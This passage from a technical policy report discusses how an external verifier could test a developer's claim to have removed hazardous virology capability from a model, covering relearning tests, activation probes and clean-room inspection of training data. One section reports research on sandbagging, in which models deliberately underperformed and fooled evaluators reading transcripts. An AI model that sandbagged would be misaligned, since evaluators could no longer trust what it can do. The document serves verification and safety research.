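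Having both checkpoints creates a further information hazard. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that comparing the two can recover more of the removed text than using the earlier one alone, in some tests about twice as much. They used models of up to about 7 billion weights and assumed that the attacker already knew the opening of each passage, so the risk for a frontier model and a virology collection is uncertain. But they removed the text by retraining without it, and a filtered model differs from its matched baseline in the same way, so the baseline needs the same protection as a pre-removal checkpoint. The subject of the removal may also be hard to hide. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, found that after some kinds of unlearning, someone with the retained training data can work out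 which topics are missing by querying the released model.

Tarn and the verifier have three realistic ways to limit these risks.

**On-site use.** The checkpoint stays on Tarn's machines, and the verifier's staff travel there to test it. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR's visit to OpenAI shows that short visits are now possible. On-site use adds no new copy to protect, but Tarn runs the computers and could see the test questions unless the tests run in a secure enclave. Tarn could also delete the checkpoint, which would prevent anyone from repeating the tests later.

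**Custody by a third party.** A safety institute or a secure laboratory keeps the checkpoint, so Tarn can no longer alter or destroy it, and verifiers can return to it when someone invents a better test. However, this gives thieves a second target. Some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend for temporary access would also suit a custodian, including logged sessions, passwords that expire automatically and systems that block exports. As a compromise, Tarn could keep an encrypted copy while the custodian keeps the only key, so that neither can use the checkpoint alone.

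**Comparing small models.** Tarn or the verifier trains two small models, one with the removal step and one without, and the verifier compares them. Small models are less capable, so a leak would do less harm. As with filtering, the value of the comparison depends on whether results from small models predict results in a large one.

For unlearning, on-site use is the best default because the checkpoint already exists and testing it there creates no new copy. Custody is worth the extra risk when the claim has to hold for years, as it does once a developer has published the weights. In either case, the agreement should set a date after the verifier's last test from which Tarn may destroy the checkpoint.

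### Whether small twins predict a large model

Very small twins are no use for capability tests. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Even without filtering, all but the largest were too weak at medical questions to show whether filtering made a difference. EleutherAI got a usable signal from models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. Its unfiltered model scored 50% on a public test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

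A safety institute could train a pair of models at that size. Each model takes about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, by the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is around 16,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. EleutherAI has published its filtered and unfiltered models, so a verifier can practice on a pair whose history is known before it tests Tarn's.

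In existing results, filtering has stronger effects in larger models, so a small pair would probably understate how much the filter weakens Tarn-1. But a small pair would also make the removal look more durable than it is, because Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up with the unfiltered baseline.

Unlearning lost durability faster than filtering did as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed only one-thirteenth as much text to catch up as the model trained with token removal, and about two-thirds as much as the model trained with document filtering. Small twins are therefore a particularly poor guide to the durability of unlearning, but the verifier can usually test the real checkpoints in that case.

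Some effects of filtering disappear in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that low-quality text harms models trained with little computation, but that large models trained for long enough perform as well with it as without it. The paper studied text quality rather than hazardous knowledge, so it does not contradict Rathi and Radford, but it does show that a pattern in small models may not hold in larger ones.

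A single small pair is therefore weak evidence. Tarn should train pairs at three or more sizes, using its real data and filter, and the verifier should choose the sizes and see every result. The verifier can then use the smaller pairs to predict the largest pair's result, and extend the trend to larger models only if that prediction was right. Even a steady trend supports only a claim about the filter, so the capability statement still needs tests on Tarn-1 itself.

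### Three access packages

Each package below includes everything in the one above it.

| Package | Claim based on filtering | Claim based on unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Queries to the released model with safeguards off; the filter's definition, thresholds and removal rates; complete lists of datasets, training runs and checkpoints; interviews; 20 business days | Queries to the released model and the pre-removal checkpoint with safeguards off; fine-tuning of the released model; a description of the forget set; the same lists, interviews and time |
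| Good | Output probabilities; fine-tuning; the filter's code, run on the verifier's own documents; samples of kept and rejected text drawn by the verifier; small twins at several sizes | Output probabilities and activations from both models; the forget set, code and settings; the checkpoint from immediately after unlearning |
| Full | The ability to run any program on the weights; searches across the whole training collection; training records; a full-size matched baseline if one exists | The ability to run any program on both sets of weights; training records; custody of the pre-removal checkpoint for later tests |

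The minimum access for checking unlearning includes fine-tuning because the verifier needs a relearning test to tell removal from suppression. Filtering has a better record on durability, so for a closed model the good package is the first that needs to include the test. The minimum for unlearning is also less ambitious than it looks, since Charnock and colleagues place one part of it, queries to earlier checkpoints, in their lowest level of access.

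With the minimum package for filtering, the verifier can test the capability statement but has to rely largely on Tarn's own account for the process and data statements. To measure how much hazardous text got through the filter, it needs at least the good package, which is a sensible target when a release depends on the filter. The full package suits models whose release would be hard to justify if the removal had failed. Tarn will decide which package the verifier gets unless a law gives the verifier power to insist.

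Once a developer publishes the weights, the verifier no longer needs permission to test the model, so it should negotiate for access to what the download does not contain: the filter, the data samples and the earlier checkpoint.

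## Testing whether the capability is gone or only hidden

Suppose the verifier uses its access to switch off Tarn-1's safeguards and ask it 868 four-option virology questions. Tarn-1 gets 27% right, compared with 25% for guessing. At least five conditions could produce this score, so it doesn't prove that the filter worked, though Tarn will want to say it does.

The knowledge may be absent, as Tarn claims. It may be suppressed, in which case a little retraining would bring it back. The elicitation may be weak, so that a different question format, more time or better tools would have raised the score. The removal step may have damaged the model so badly that it would fail a test on any subject. Or the model may be *sandbagging*, which means doing worse on a test than it could, either because somebody trained it to or because its training accidentally produced the habit.

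Four kinds of test help to separate these explanations: ordinary questions, strong elicitation, inspection of internal activations, and relearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI ran a version of each on its filtered models. The study is a good worked example because EleutherAI had trained the models itself and knew which ones had been trained on the hazardous text.

### Ordinary questions

The verifier can use ordinary questions to rule out general damage if it also tests harmless neighbouring subjects and general knowledge, as it would when comparing checkpoints from before and after unlearning. Using more questions also makes the score more precise. A model that only guesses will usually score within 3 percentage points of 25% on 868 questions, but could easily be 8 points off on 100.

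To build its filter, EleutherAI had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. The "strong" filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms. That removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept many, so the filter removed only 5.0%. Even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on the same number of tokens, so the unfiltered model is a matched baseline.

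The test, WMDP-Bio, needed repairs before it could give useful results. It is a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. EleutherAI dropped those 405, which left 868. It also made a second version that hides the options from the model and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

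| Model | Options visible | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely changed the models' general knowledge, so it did not damage them. Both filtered models scored about the same as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were visible. This may be because ordinary biology knowledge is enough to eliminate some wrong options. A verifier that used only one format would have reported complete removal with the options hidden, or partial removal with them visible.

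### Strong elicitation

If a model scores low on plain questions about a hazardous subject but normally elsewhere, the capability may be absent or suppressed, the testers may not have elicited it well, or the model may be sandbagging. The next step is to try hard to raise the score by putting solved examples in the prompt, searching for better wording, allowing many attempts, supplying tools, or briefly training the model on the test's format.

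EleutherAI was concerned that its filter might have removed exam-style text along with the biology, which could have lowered the filtered model's score by leaving it unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, it trained both the filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which it had removed the hazardous terms. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, the filtered model's 2-point gain might have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge.

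Another experiment showed that filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. EleutherAI had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats, then gave its models each question along with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well, although they lacked the facts themselves.

Tarn announced that Tarn-1 "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon", but a model that can search the web has access to far more information than its weights contain. The verifier should therefore test Tarn-1 with and without search and report the two results separately. A high score with search would refute Tarn's announcement but would not show that the filter had failed.

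EleutherAI also tried *circuit breaking*, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Adding it to a filtered model stopped the model from using the supplied abstract. But none of the models' defenses withstood further training on hazardous biology combined with the open-book questions.

If strong elicitation does not raise the score, the verifier has ruled out only the kinds of weak elicitation it thought to try.

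### Internal activations

A verifier can look for knowledge that Tarn-1 doesn't reveal in its answers by recording the model's activations on questions with known answers and training a probe to identify the correct option from them. If the probe then succeeds on new questions that the model itself gets wrong, that is evidence of suppression or sandbagging. The verifier should run the same procedure on a model known to lack virology knowledge, since a probe can learn some virology from its own training examples.

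Testers can also change a model's activations while it is working, to see whether this leads to better answers. When EleutherAI tried this on its filtered models, it worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the changes had made the models better at guessing among visible options, rather than uncovering knowledge of biology. If they had tested only with the options visible, they might have concluded that their filter had left the knowledge in place.

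So a positive result needs to be confirmed in a second format before anyone accuses Tarn of hiding something. A negative result is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the weights may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

### Catching deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is the hardest of the five explanations to exclude, because it makes the tests themselves unreliable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer could cause it by mistake, for example by using a shallow unlearning method that fails to remove the capability.

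Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were honest. A second team, which did not know which was which, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. To win, the second team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%, with readable evidence for each accusation.

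In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours to examine the code-named models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations, but they could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct solutions per test.

| Model | Truth | Estimate after phase 1 | Estimate after phase 2 |
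|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators judged one model in five correctly in the first phase and two in five in the second, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy.

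Reading transcripts and varying prompts did badly at both catching sandbaggers and clearing honest models. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes, while harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-argument, made honest models look suspicious. The probes did better and gave a correct signal on one sandbagger, but some quirks also set them off, and the evaluators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

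Training the model on a single correct solution from the same test worked best. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The evaluators ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis suggests that it would have revealed Oak's sandbagging too. Training on solutions from other tests did not work, and neither did training the model not to refuse. However, training on one solution sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. After the game, the researchers tried more methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Several looked promising, but this is weak evidence that they would work for an evaluator who doesn't know.

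Taylor and colleagues decline to give an error rate, because they had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of evaluators. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model. The researchers had also trained the sandbagging in directly, and a tendency that arose during ordinary training might be harder to remove, or easier to spot if the model wrote out its reasoning. The tests all had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack.

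Verifying a removal claim is somewhat easier than the evaluators' job was, because the verifier does not have to decide whether Tarn-1 is sandbagging. If training on one worked solution raises Tarn-1's virology score from 27% to 65%, the capability statement is false whatever caused the low score, because one solution cannot teach a model virology. This training should therefore be routine before anyone records a low score. But a correct solution to a dangerous task is itself hazardous, as are many of the test questions.

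### Relearning curves

A relearning test extends the same idea by training the model on a whole body of text instead of one example, while the verifier repeats the questions at intervals. The *relearning curve* is the score *s(t)* after training on *t* tokens of that text. Some researchers count training steps instead of tokens.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The first is the relearning cost, the smallest *t* at which the score reaches the agreed mark. The second is the share of the lost ground that the model has recovered:

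R(t) = (s(t) − s(0)) / (b − s(0))

Here *b* is the score of the matched baseline, or of the pre-removal checkpoint, before any extra training.

The invented scores below are for a four-option virology test on which the matched baseline scores 70%.

| Tokens of virology text | Suppressed model | Ignorant model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| 1 million | 58% | 28% | 25% |
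| 5 million | 66% | 31% | 25% |
| 20 million | 69% | 38% | 26% |
| 100 million | 70% | 52% | 27% |
| 300 million | 71% | 61% | 29% |

The suppressed and ignorant models start with the same score. After 1 million tokens of training, the suppressed model has recovered 31 of the 43 missing points, or 72%, and the ignorant one 2%. If the agreed mark is a score of 60%, the suppressed model reaches it after between 1 and 5 million tokens, while the ignorant one needs more than 100 million. The suppressed model recovers faster because its weights already hold the knowledge that the ignorant one has to learn. Judging by the curves alone, removal looks most durable in the damaged model, so the verifier should also test general knowledge at every point on the curve.

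A curve is hard to interpret on its own, so the verifier needs comparisons. Running the matched baseline through the same training shows how much of any rise comes from better test technique. Doing the same with a second model, known to have been trained without material on the subject, shows what the curve looks like when the knowledge is absent, though this model will usually have to be smaller.

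The result of a relearning test can depend on the training text. EleutherAI compared training on 150 million tokens of scientific papers, from the collection used to write the test questions, with training on 150 million tokens of documents that its own filter had ranked as most hazardous. The papers raised scores more. If Tarn supplies poor text for the test, Tarn-1 will look more resistant to relearning than it is.

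Retraining can also teach the model the answers instead of revealing what it still knows. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them, and tested it only on the other 20%. They chose the two groups to overlap as little as possible, so the retraining could teach the model little about the facts in the test. If the score on those facts rises, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

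### What happened to unlearned models

Unlearned models mostly behave like the suppressed model in the table. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to several models and ran a relearning test on 11 of the resulting checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. The test was deliberately small, with five passes over 50 documents from the material the methods had tried to remove. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on general knowledge.

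| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology after unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
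| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Obliviate | 70.0% | 70.7% | 65.9% |
| RSV | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.7% |

RMU, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, seemed to work before the relearning test. It had cut the biology score by more than half and lowered the general knowledge score by only one point. Training on 50 documents then restored almost all of the lost biology score. The same happened with the next four methods in the table, and all five ended within about a point of the original score. The study had no comparison model that lacked the knowledge from the start, but 50 documents are unlikely to contain the answers to most of 1,273 varied questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights throughout.

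Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA resisted relearning only because they had ruined the model. The last three methods, by contrast, had never removed anything. A verifier who saw only the scores after relearning would have ranked the three ruined models as the safest. That ranking would be correct in a sense, but nobody would want to use those models.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign that would not require retraining. For every weight they adjusted, they measured how much a small change in that weight alters the model's prediction error on a given text, and compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning. RMU shifted the sensitivities by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same field and 0.2% for general text, so it affected harmless biology and computing nearly as much as the hazardous material. Gradient ascent shifted them by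 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3% for the same three kinds of text, a clear sign of general damage.

Across the 11 checkpoints, those with a larger internal shift on hazardous text tended to recover more in the relearning test (rank correlation 0.65). A developer might hope for the opposite, that a large shift means the knowledge is gone. Because this result comes from only 11 checkpoints of one model, a large shift is a reason to run a relearning test but can't replace one.

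Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a shift in sensitivity may reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses the knowledge, and that the shift depends on the text used to measure it. Nobody knows where a model's weights store a given piece of knowledge, so they could not check whether the measure points to the right place. They ran the relearning test at only one strength. A stronger test would recover more from every checkpoint, so they claim only that the test ranks the checkpoints.

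The results also varied between models. On Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger than the Llama model, nearly all the methods left the biology score at or slightly above its original 81.5%. RMU, which had cut Llama's score by more than half, left Qwen's at 83.0%. Tarn therefore could not support a claim about its own model by citing a method's published results on a different one.

### What happened to filtered models

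EleutherAI's filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training on papers about biological threats as existing safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, making two passes over 24,453 papers, about 300 million tokens in all. They gave the same training to the unfiltered model and to versions of it that had undergone circuit breaking.

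The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could unintentionally restore suppressed knowledge. A verifier can add a run on harmless text to its relearning test with little extra work and without handling anything dangerous.

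EleutherAI does not present 300 million tokens as a large obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand more. It expects good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and notes that the papers and questions used here, which also cover other hazardous subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly hazardous text might be even harder to collect, but the researchers did not study how the effort needed to collect such text relates to its effect.

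The evidence comes from text-only models of a single size that were not trained to follow instructions, tested with multiple-choice questions on a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering may also work poorly for some kinds of behaviour. EleutherAI tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly harder than unfiltered models to retrain to answer harmful requests. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. If so, the relearning results support claims about a model's virology knowledge better than claims that it won't help with harmful requests.

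### Whether slow relearning proves that the data was absent

Slow relearning in Tarn-1 would not show that Tarn filtered its training data. In these results, suppressed models relearned quickly and filtered ones slowly, but there are now ways to make relearning slow without keeping the data out of training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of their training text, but kept the most medical quarter of the discarded text for unlearning. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning technique, on that quarter. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

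| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The larger DETER model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn as the model that had only gone through document filtering, and its general performance was nearly the same. But its training had included medical text from the start. If Tarn had used this method with virology, its model could pass a demanding relearning test even though Tarn's claim to have filtered the hazardous material out of the training data was misleading at best.

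The table also undermines the opposite inference, that fast relearning proves hidden knowledge. The larger filtered model had never trained on the discarded documents, yet it caught up after 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005% of the text it had trained on. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted relearning through 300 million tokens. The two studies differ in subject, filter and model size, but the main difference is probably the measure. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi found that the DETER model, long after it had caught up at predicting medical papers, still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions. The agreed mark for a relearning test should therefore be a task score.

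One of their side experiments shows that the starting score can mislead. The training program keeps running averages of recent weight changes. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared those averages, the model looked much worse at medicine at the end of pretraining, but most of this apparent suppression vanished within the first few steps of retraining. In a model with 224 million weights, the version that had looked three times as strongly suppressed was easier to retrain.

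Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that their method would work on hazardous capabilities or on models with more than about 1 billion weights. All their models eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 long novels.

An unlearned model can resist relearning too. Xiao and colleagues began by asking why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations on the unwanted text vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts them along the few directions with high variance, and retraining reverses exactly those shifts first. In the researchers' approximation, the share of the shift along direction *k* that retraining has undone after *T* steps is

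1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose that c σₖ² is 0.1 for one direction and 0.001 for another. After 30 steps, retraining has undone 95% of the shift along the first and 3% along the second.

They therefore designed a method that targets the low-variance directions, and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cyberattacks. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered that to 28.7%, and retraining on the other facts brought it back to 54.6%. The new method, combined with two existing ones, lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The general knowledge score stayed within half a point of the original. This model had learned the material before unlearning, yet it relearned it slowly. The result does not show whether the knowledge is gone or would return with longer retraining.

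A slow curve therefore supports the durability statement, up to the amount and kind of retraining that the verifier tried. For many decisions durability matters most, since a person trying to restore the capability faces the same difficulty whether the developer filtered the data or trained against the capability. A slow curve does not establish the data statement, however. If Tarn-1 relearns much more slowly than a model of similar size that was never trained on the subject, something other than filtering is probably at work, and the verifier should ask Tarn what it is. To find out whether hazardous virology was in the training data, and how the training program used it, the verifier has to examine the data and the code.

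## Inspecting the training data and filter without taking a copy

If the 10 billion documents in Tarn's training collection average 1,000 tokens each, they come to about 40 terabytes of text, which would fit on a few hard drives. Courts can force a developer to hand over such data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes an order for OpenAI to produce a training dataset under a sealed security protocol. But a prudent verifier shouldn't want to guard a copy, because it would contain trade secrets, other people's copyrighted work and, if the verifier asked for the rejected documents too, a ready-made collection of hazardous virology.

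The verifier therefore has to learn what it needs while the data stays with Tarn. There is no standard way to do this. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) found no standardised audit tools for confirming that a developer had applied a filter. But there are useful precedents. Since 2024, authors and publishers suing AI developers over copyright have searched or sampled the developers' data under court supervision, and academics have studied social media records in similar ways.

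### A clean room at the developer's site

A *clean room* is a controlled setting in which a verifier examines material but can take out only agreed results. Anthropic and three authors who sued it, led by Andrea Bartz, agreed on detailed rules for one in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). An inspection under those rules goes as follows:

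1. Anthropic puts the data, with a directory of the files, on a computer that has no internet connection. The computer stands in a secure room at Anthropic's offices or another place it chooses.
2. The inspectors give five business days' notice of each visit after the first. They sign a confidentiality agreement, show identification, and leave phones and drives outside.
3. They search the data with the programming language Python and a few standard packages. If they want other tools or files, they supply them five days ahead, and Anthropic may object.
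4. They can take notes but cannot copy data into them. Anthropic's staff may watch from outside the room, solely to make sure that nobody records or copies anything.
5. To take an extract away, they save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Anthropic has five business days to release it or object, and the court settles any dispute that the two sides cannot.

The last step needs stricter rules when a developer claims to have removed hazardous capabilities. Hazardous extracts should never leave the room, so the verifier would take out only counts and document numbers. Someone other than a judge would also need to settle objections.

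OpenAI had agreed to a similar room in 2024 for a group of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism reported that this was the first time the company had let outsiders view its training data. According to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024), the computer in the room was not connected to the internet or other networks.

A case brought by The New York Times and other publishers gives a better idea of what an inspection is like. In a joint letter to the court in November 2024, the publishers wrote that they had spent 27 person-days on the inspection, and that nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week had kept them out for many hours. They said they had found millions of their works but did not know how many more there were. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the collection ran to hundreds of terabytes, that it had built a dedicated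 computing environment for the inspectors, and that the publishers' own malformed searches had overwhelmed the file system.

Later that month, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers had requested a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where they should not have been storing results. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and the publishers only had to run the searches again. On either account, the inspectors' work was at risk because the developer administered the machine. Tarn's verifier should therefore keep a second, encrypted copy of its results in the room, on a drive that Tarn's staff cannot change.

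An index might have spared both sides some of this trouble, because without one a computer has to read the whole collection for every search. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for open collections of training text, such as Dolma, that counts how often a phrase occurs and finds the documents that contain it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a version whose search time does not grow with the collection and whose index is 7% of the size of a conventional one, which makes it practical to search petabytes.

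Tarn could build such an index, and the verifier could look up distinctive sentences from papers it considers hazardous. This finds exact wording but not paraphrases or translations. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search with a similar limit. To obtain documents that an open model, OLMo 2, had never seen, the researchers searched all 13 parts of its released pretraining and mid-training data, about 9 terabytes, and replaced 156 documents that overlapped with the data. The search could detect only matches of 40 words or more, and the researchers warn that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

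An index may also be incomplete. The verifier can check by drawing 3,000 documents at random from the underlying files and searching the index for a sentence from each. If every search succeeds, the index is unlikely to omit more than 1 document in 1,000.

That check doesn't cover files that never reached the room. OpenAI offered the publishers the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search". Anthropic and the authors left the scope to later negotiation. If Tarn left out a folder by mistake, the verifier could notice by comparing the directory with the document and token counts in the training logs. The comparison would not reveal that Tarn had prepared a cleaner collection and matching logs for the visit.

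The verifier should also ask which searches Tarn has already run. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did not have tools to search its training datasets efficiently. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had already searched for their content and had hidden this for two years. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, a developer's own earlier searches are evidence that an interviewer can easily ask about on the first day.

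### Remote queries that return only approved results

The verifier can also work remotely and send questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined to study recommendations on Dailymotion, a French video platform.

Dailymotion uploaded its data to a secure server and gave outside researchers some mock data, so they could write their code without seeing the real records. The researchers then proposed testing whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers received only the results, which showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in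 similar pilots.

Tarn's verifier could use the same procedure to ask how many kept documents came from each source, how many contain a particular pair of virology terms, or how many scored just below the filter's threshold. The verifier would see only the counts, while Tarn would see every question and therefore much of what the verifier considers dangerous. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could also refuse any question. The verifier should list each refusal in its finding, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a missing question was refused or never asked.

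Answers can be wrong even when the owner means well. Facebook gave academics a large dataset about links shared on its platform, then announced in September 2021 that it had accidentally left out roughly half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had just published a study based on the data. They reran it in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%.

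Their main conclusion survived. The error had shown up as a mismatch with data from Nielsen, an audience measurement company, which gave 7% from the start when restricted to the same kinds of links. The researchers had noticed the gap without knowing its cause. A verifier likewise needs outside data to check Tarn's answers against. If Tarn says it used a certain public web crawl, for example, the verifier can count the virology terms in the crawl itself and see whether Tarn's figures before and after filtering are plausible.

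*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that confirming an answer about whether something is in the training data requires access to the data. So remote queries work best if the verifier also visits at least once and repeats a random selection of the queries on Tarn's files.

### The verifier's classifier, run by the developer

The verifier can look for hazardous virology with its own classifier, which is less crude than counting words. It measures the classifier's accuracy on documents of known type, then gives the program to Tarn. Tarn runs it on every kept document and returns the number of documents at each score, along with their identifiers. The verifier then picks flagged documents at random and reads them in the clean room.

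OpenAI proposed a simpler version for chat logs in a draft order submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). OpenAI would have drawn two random samples of 5 million records each, searched them for terms such as the publishers' names and "paywall", and given the publishers only a table of hits for each term. The publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to draw the samples and count the hits correctly.

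Running a classifier with 150 million weights on Tarn's 10 billion documents would take about 2,100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or a day on 90 of them. Training even one of the small twin models would take much more compute.

The number of flagged documents can be far higher than the number of hazardous ones. Suppose 100,000 hazardous documents got past Tarn's filter, and the verifier's classifier catches 90% of hazardous documents but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. It will flag 90,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. If the verifier reads 10,000 flagged documents at random, it should find about 89 hazardous ones, enough to estimate the number that got through to within about 20%. However, this estimate depends on the 90% figure, which the verifier measured on other text.

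Tarn could skip some files or change the scores. To detect this, the verifier can run the classifier on a few thousand random documents in the clean room and compare its scores with Tarn's. Tarn could also study the classifier and learn how to get documents past it. A *secure enclave*, hardware that runs a program on data that even the machine's operator cannot read, might prevent that. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two evaluators used enclaves to test a Google model with prompts Google could not see. Running a hidden classifier over 40 terabytes would be a much bigger job.

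| Arrangement | What the verifier sees | What Tarn sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | Any document in the room | Requests for tools and extracts, and perhaps the searches | Missing files, a collection prepared for the visit, lost work |
| Remote queries | Approved results | Every question and the code behind it | Vetoes, incomplete data, wrong answers |
| Verifier's classifier | Scores for every document, plus the flagged ones it reads | The classifier, unless an enclave hides it | Skipped files, altered scores, hazards the classifier doesn't recognise |

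The classifier covers the most text with the least exposure, and Tarn has no good reason to refuse a clean room big enough for reading the samples. Using both is a better default than using either alone. The verifier should reserve remote queries for follow-up questions.

### How much a random sample can prove

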